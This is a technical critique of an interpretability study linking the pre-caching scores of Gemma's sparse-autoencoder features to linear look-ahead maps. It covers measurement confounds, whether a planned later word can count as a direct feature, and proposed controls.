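Testing every $r$ partly solves this problem, because a feature that lies along the strongest directions will have a high cosine even at small values of $r$. But most values of $r$ may be irrelevant. Lombardo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a next-token map needed only 3 to 10% of its directions to match its full performance. If Gemma's look-ahead maps are similar, only the first 70 to 230 directions matter much, and a negative correlation at $r = 1{,}500$ would mostly reflect directions that hardly affect the predictions. One could check this by reducing each map to its first $r$ directions and measuring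 how much its predictions change, which is the criterion Lombardo and colleagues propose for their maps.

The cosine also does not reflect how often or how strongly a feature is active. A rough measure of a feature's contribution is the share of tokens where it is active, times the square of its strength, times the square of the map's gain, which is the factor by which the map stretches the feature.

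| Feature | Share of tokens where it is active | Strength when active | Gain | Average squared contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1 in 10 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| N | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.002 |

The map responds three times as strongly to feature N, but M contributes about a hundred times as much to its output overall.

Frequency also affects which features the map learns to read. Training lowers the average loss, and reading a rare feature reduces that average only slightly, even if the feature is very informative when active, so the map learns mostly from common features. If features with a high Q(w) are rarer in the Pile, they could have lower cosines for that reason alone. It isn't clear whether they are rarer, because code features appear at both ends of the range of Q(w).

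A further problem is that the two measurements use different directions for the same feature. An SAE's encoder calculates a feature's strength from the inner product of the hidden state and the feature's encoder direction, while its decoder rebuilds the hidden state using a separate decoder direction for each feature. Deleting a feature removes its decoder direction, so Q(w) measures the effect of that direction, but Rofin and colleagues calculate the cosine from the encoder direction.

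When features overlap, the direction an encoder reads to measure a feature can differ considerably from the direction that feature adds to the hidden state. Suppose feature A adds $(1, 0)$ and feature B adds $(0.6, 0.8)$. To measure A without interference from B, the encoder must read from $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to B's direction.

| The map reads only from | Map's response to feature A | Cosine with A's encoder direction |
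|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 0.6 |
| $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.6 | 0 |

The first map doesn't use feature A and the second does, but the cosine suggests the opposite.

The Gemma Scope SAEs (Lieberum et al., 2024) set a feature to zero unless its strength exceeds a threshold. A linear map has no threshold, so it also reads from the feature's encoder direction on tokens where the feature is inactive. A small angle may therefore reflect other information that lies along the same direction.

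Errors like these would normally weaken a correlation rather than give it a consistent sign. They threaten the conclusion only if they affect features with a high Q(w) differently from the rest. For the choice of direction, one could check this by recalculating the cosines from the decoder directions in the published SAE weights.

### From a correlation to a contribution

Even if the cosine measured use perfectly, a correlation across features wouldn't show how much of look-ahead comes from pre-caching. Suppose 90 of 100 features have a low Q(w) and each contribute one unit to the prediction of later tokens. The other ten have a high Q(w), but nine of them contribute nothing and one contributes 50 units. The rank correlation between Q(w) and contribution is negative, yet the ten features with a high Q(w) supply 50 of the 140 units, or about 36%.

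A mixture like this is plausible because pre-cached features are so varied. If many of them are like the one an induction head uses, they could produce a negative correlation even though features like Austin at "Texas" are important for look-ahead.

The two measures also cover different distances. Q(w) counts effects up to about ten tokens after the feature's peak, but the maps look at most five tokens ahead. A feature the model stores for use eight tokens later could therefore have a high Q(w) and be useless to every map.

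If many pre-cached features don't help to predict particular tokens, that is still a good reason to treat pre-caching and look-ahead as separate phenomena. But supporting Rofin and colleagues' further claim, that pre-cached features contribute less to look-ahead than direct ones do, requires measuring the contributions themselves.

### Other sources of look-ahead

Even if look-ahead depends mainly on features with a low Q(w), predictions at different positions may not need similar features, because Q(w) doesn't account for circuit sharing, which can produce a feature at a position where it isn't needed. Such features can be consistent with the version of the breadcrumbs hypothesis that predicts only a small myopia gap, but not with Rofin and colleagues' explanation.

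The map could also infer a later token from the model's prediction of the next one. The state at "in" contains a prediction of "New", and "York" often follows "New", so a map could learn this association and predict "York" without any other information about the city. The model doesn't need to make this inference at "in", because it receives "New" as input at the next position. The feature the map uses would then be needed only for the next token, and the look-ahead would come from the fact that certain words often follow one another.

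This may explain a good deal of linear look-ahead at short distances. Pal and colleagues' linear methods beat a table of word pairs by only a few points. Lombardo and colleagues also found information about the next token in early layers. Their maps ranked the model's eventual choice first at about 20% of positions from the first layer, and at 35% by the end of the first phase, which covers about a fifth of the layers on average. Layer 15 of Gemma's 26 therefore probably contains plenty of such information for a look-ahead map to use.

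It is less likely to explain look-ahead at longer distances. Knowing that the next word is "New" helps little in predicting the word five places later, so a map that predicts that word must rely more on the topic or structure of the text. The negative correlation holds for those maps too, which is some evidence for breadcrumbs, provided the maps predict well enough at that distance for their directions to be meaningful.

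Rofin and colleagues could test more directly whether predictions at different positions need similar features by comparing each look-ahead map with a map for the next token ($t = 0$). The experiment they describe doesn't include this comparison, which would require only one more map. If the features are similar, the two maps should read from similar directions.

Principal angles are a natural measure of the overlap between two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Lombardo and colleagues use the average cosine of these angles to compare maps from neighboring layers. For two random subspaces that each span 10% of the dimensions, the typical cosine would be about 0.32, so a value well above that would be evidence for shared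 features.

To compare what the two maps read from, one would have to change their procedure and apply the SVD to each map in full. They write the map as $I + A$, where $I$ leaves the hidden state unchanged and $A$ is a correction, and apply the SVD only to $A$. This identifies the directions that the map corrects most. A direction that already has the right form for the output layer needs no correction, so it wouldn't appear among them even if the prediction depended on it. Both maps should also read from the same layer, because Lombardo and colleagues found that the directions change with depth.

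A large overlap wouldn't be conclusive by itself, because a map that predicts "York" from "New" would also use the directions that predict "New". Giving the look-ahead map the true next token as an additional input would rule this out. Anything the hidden state still contributed would have to be information about "York" that "New" doesn't supply.

### A plan can count as direct

Inferring the absence of planning from breadcrumbs is the weakest step in the argument. A representation of a later word can affect the next token, in which case it counts as mainly direct under Q(w).

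Suppose a model is about to write "an accountant", and deleting its "accountant" feature lowers the probability of "an" from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises that of "a" from 0.2 to 0.8. The change in the next prediction is 0.83. The text stays the same, so the model still receives "an" at the next position and can recompute the noun from the definition. If the probability of "accountant" at that position falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and the other tokens gain the difference in proportion to their probabilities, the change is 0.12. With no other effects, Q(w) is 0.12/0.83, or about 0.14.

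So a feature that represents a later word and influences the choice of an earlier one can have a low Q(w). Hanna and Ameisen count this influence on the words before the planned one as part of what makes a representation a plan. They note that Wu and colleagues study representations that don't help with the next token, which is nearly the opposite requirement. If look-ahead maps read from features like "accountant", planning would strengthen the negative correlation that Rofin and colleagues present as evidence against it.

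A test by Kim and Lee makes it unlikely that learning fixed phrases such as "an accountant" is the general explanation for how models choose between "a" and "an". They created artificial tokens, placed them in Chinese sentences and asked the models for an English translation. The models had never seen these tokens, so they could not have learned them as part of a phrase. Changing only the part of a token's vector that encodes whether it starts with a vowel sound still shifted the models' preference between "a" and "an".

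Q(w) may not measure these features in the contexts where they serve as plans. Hanna and Ameisen found that the planning features they studied represent a word and are active outside planning contexts too. Rofin and colleagues calculated Q(w) from the texts on which each feature is most active. For a feature that represents accountants, those would probably be texts that already mention accountants, so its Q(w) would describe its role in those texts rather than immediately before "an".

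The test could miss long-range plans for a different reason. The maps summarise ordinary text, where rhymes and planned lines of code are rare, and so few positions would hardly affect the maps' directions. In the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the newline on average, which is farther ahead than any of the maps reach.

The best reply is that Rofin and colleagues may mean something narrower by "implicit planning". If they mean only storing information for later use, the last step follows from the earlier ones, and the "accountant" feature isn't a counterexample because it would be a breadcrumb that happens to represent a future word. But then the result has no bearing on the hidden planning that worries some researchers, in which a model chooses a later word and shapes its text to reach it.

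### Missing controls

The simplest improvement would be to measure each feature's contribution to look-ahead directly. For feature $j$ with strength $a_j$ and decoder direction $d_j$, one could remove the feature from the hidden state and calculate how much worse the look-ahead map becomes on average,

$$C_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell\big(W_t(h - a_j d_j)\big) - \ell\big(W_t h\big)\big] ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the later token after the output layer. This takes account of how often the feature is active, its strength, the singular values and the effect on the actual prediction. It uses the same decoder direction as the deletion behind Q(w). Because several features may carry the same information, one should also remove them in groups, for example the thousand with the highest Q(w) and then the thousand with the lowest.

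Other comparisons would show whether the correlation has a simpler explanation.

| Control | Explanation it would test |
|---|---|
| Compare features that are active equally often | Maps learn too little about rare features |
| Compare features from equally predictable texts | Predictability affects both Q(w) and the map |
| Train a map on shuffled targets | The hidden states' own structure produces the correlation |
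| Give the map the true next token | The map works out later tokens from the next one |
| Calculate Q(w) for noun features just before "a" or "an" | Plans count as direct features |

The shuffled-target control is needed because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and a map might favor the high-variance directions whatever it is trained to predict. If a map trained on shuffled targets gave a similar negative correlation, the result would have nothing to do with look-ahead.

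For the last control, researchers could use Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding planning features. It selects features that are active at the end of the prompt and either promote the planned noun or have that noun in five of their ten most activating texts.

The experiment should also cover more than one layer. Look-ahead in GPT-J peaked in the middle of the network, and a feature's Q(w) depends on the layer where it is deleted. Lieberum and colleagues published SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, so repeating the test would require new maps and deletions but no new SAEs.

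The most direct test of the breadcrumbs hypothesis is to train look-ahead maps on both normally and myopically trained models, and compare the maps' accuracy with that of a word-pair table. This requires neither Q(w) nor angles, and Rofin and colleagues have already trained small models of both kinds on children's stories. If the maps worked equally well on the myopic models, look-ahead in those models wouldn't depend on later losses, and we would still need to find out how much of it comes from circuit sharing. If the maps worked much worse on the myopic models, pre-caching would be an important source of look-ahead, even if most pre-cached features predict no particular token.
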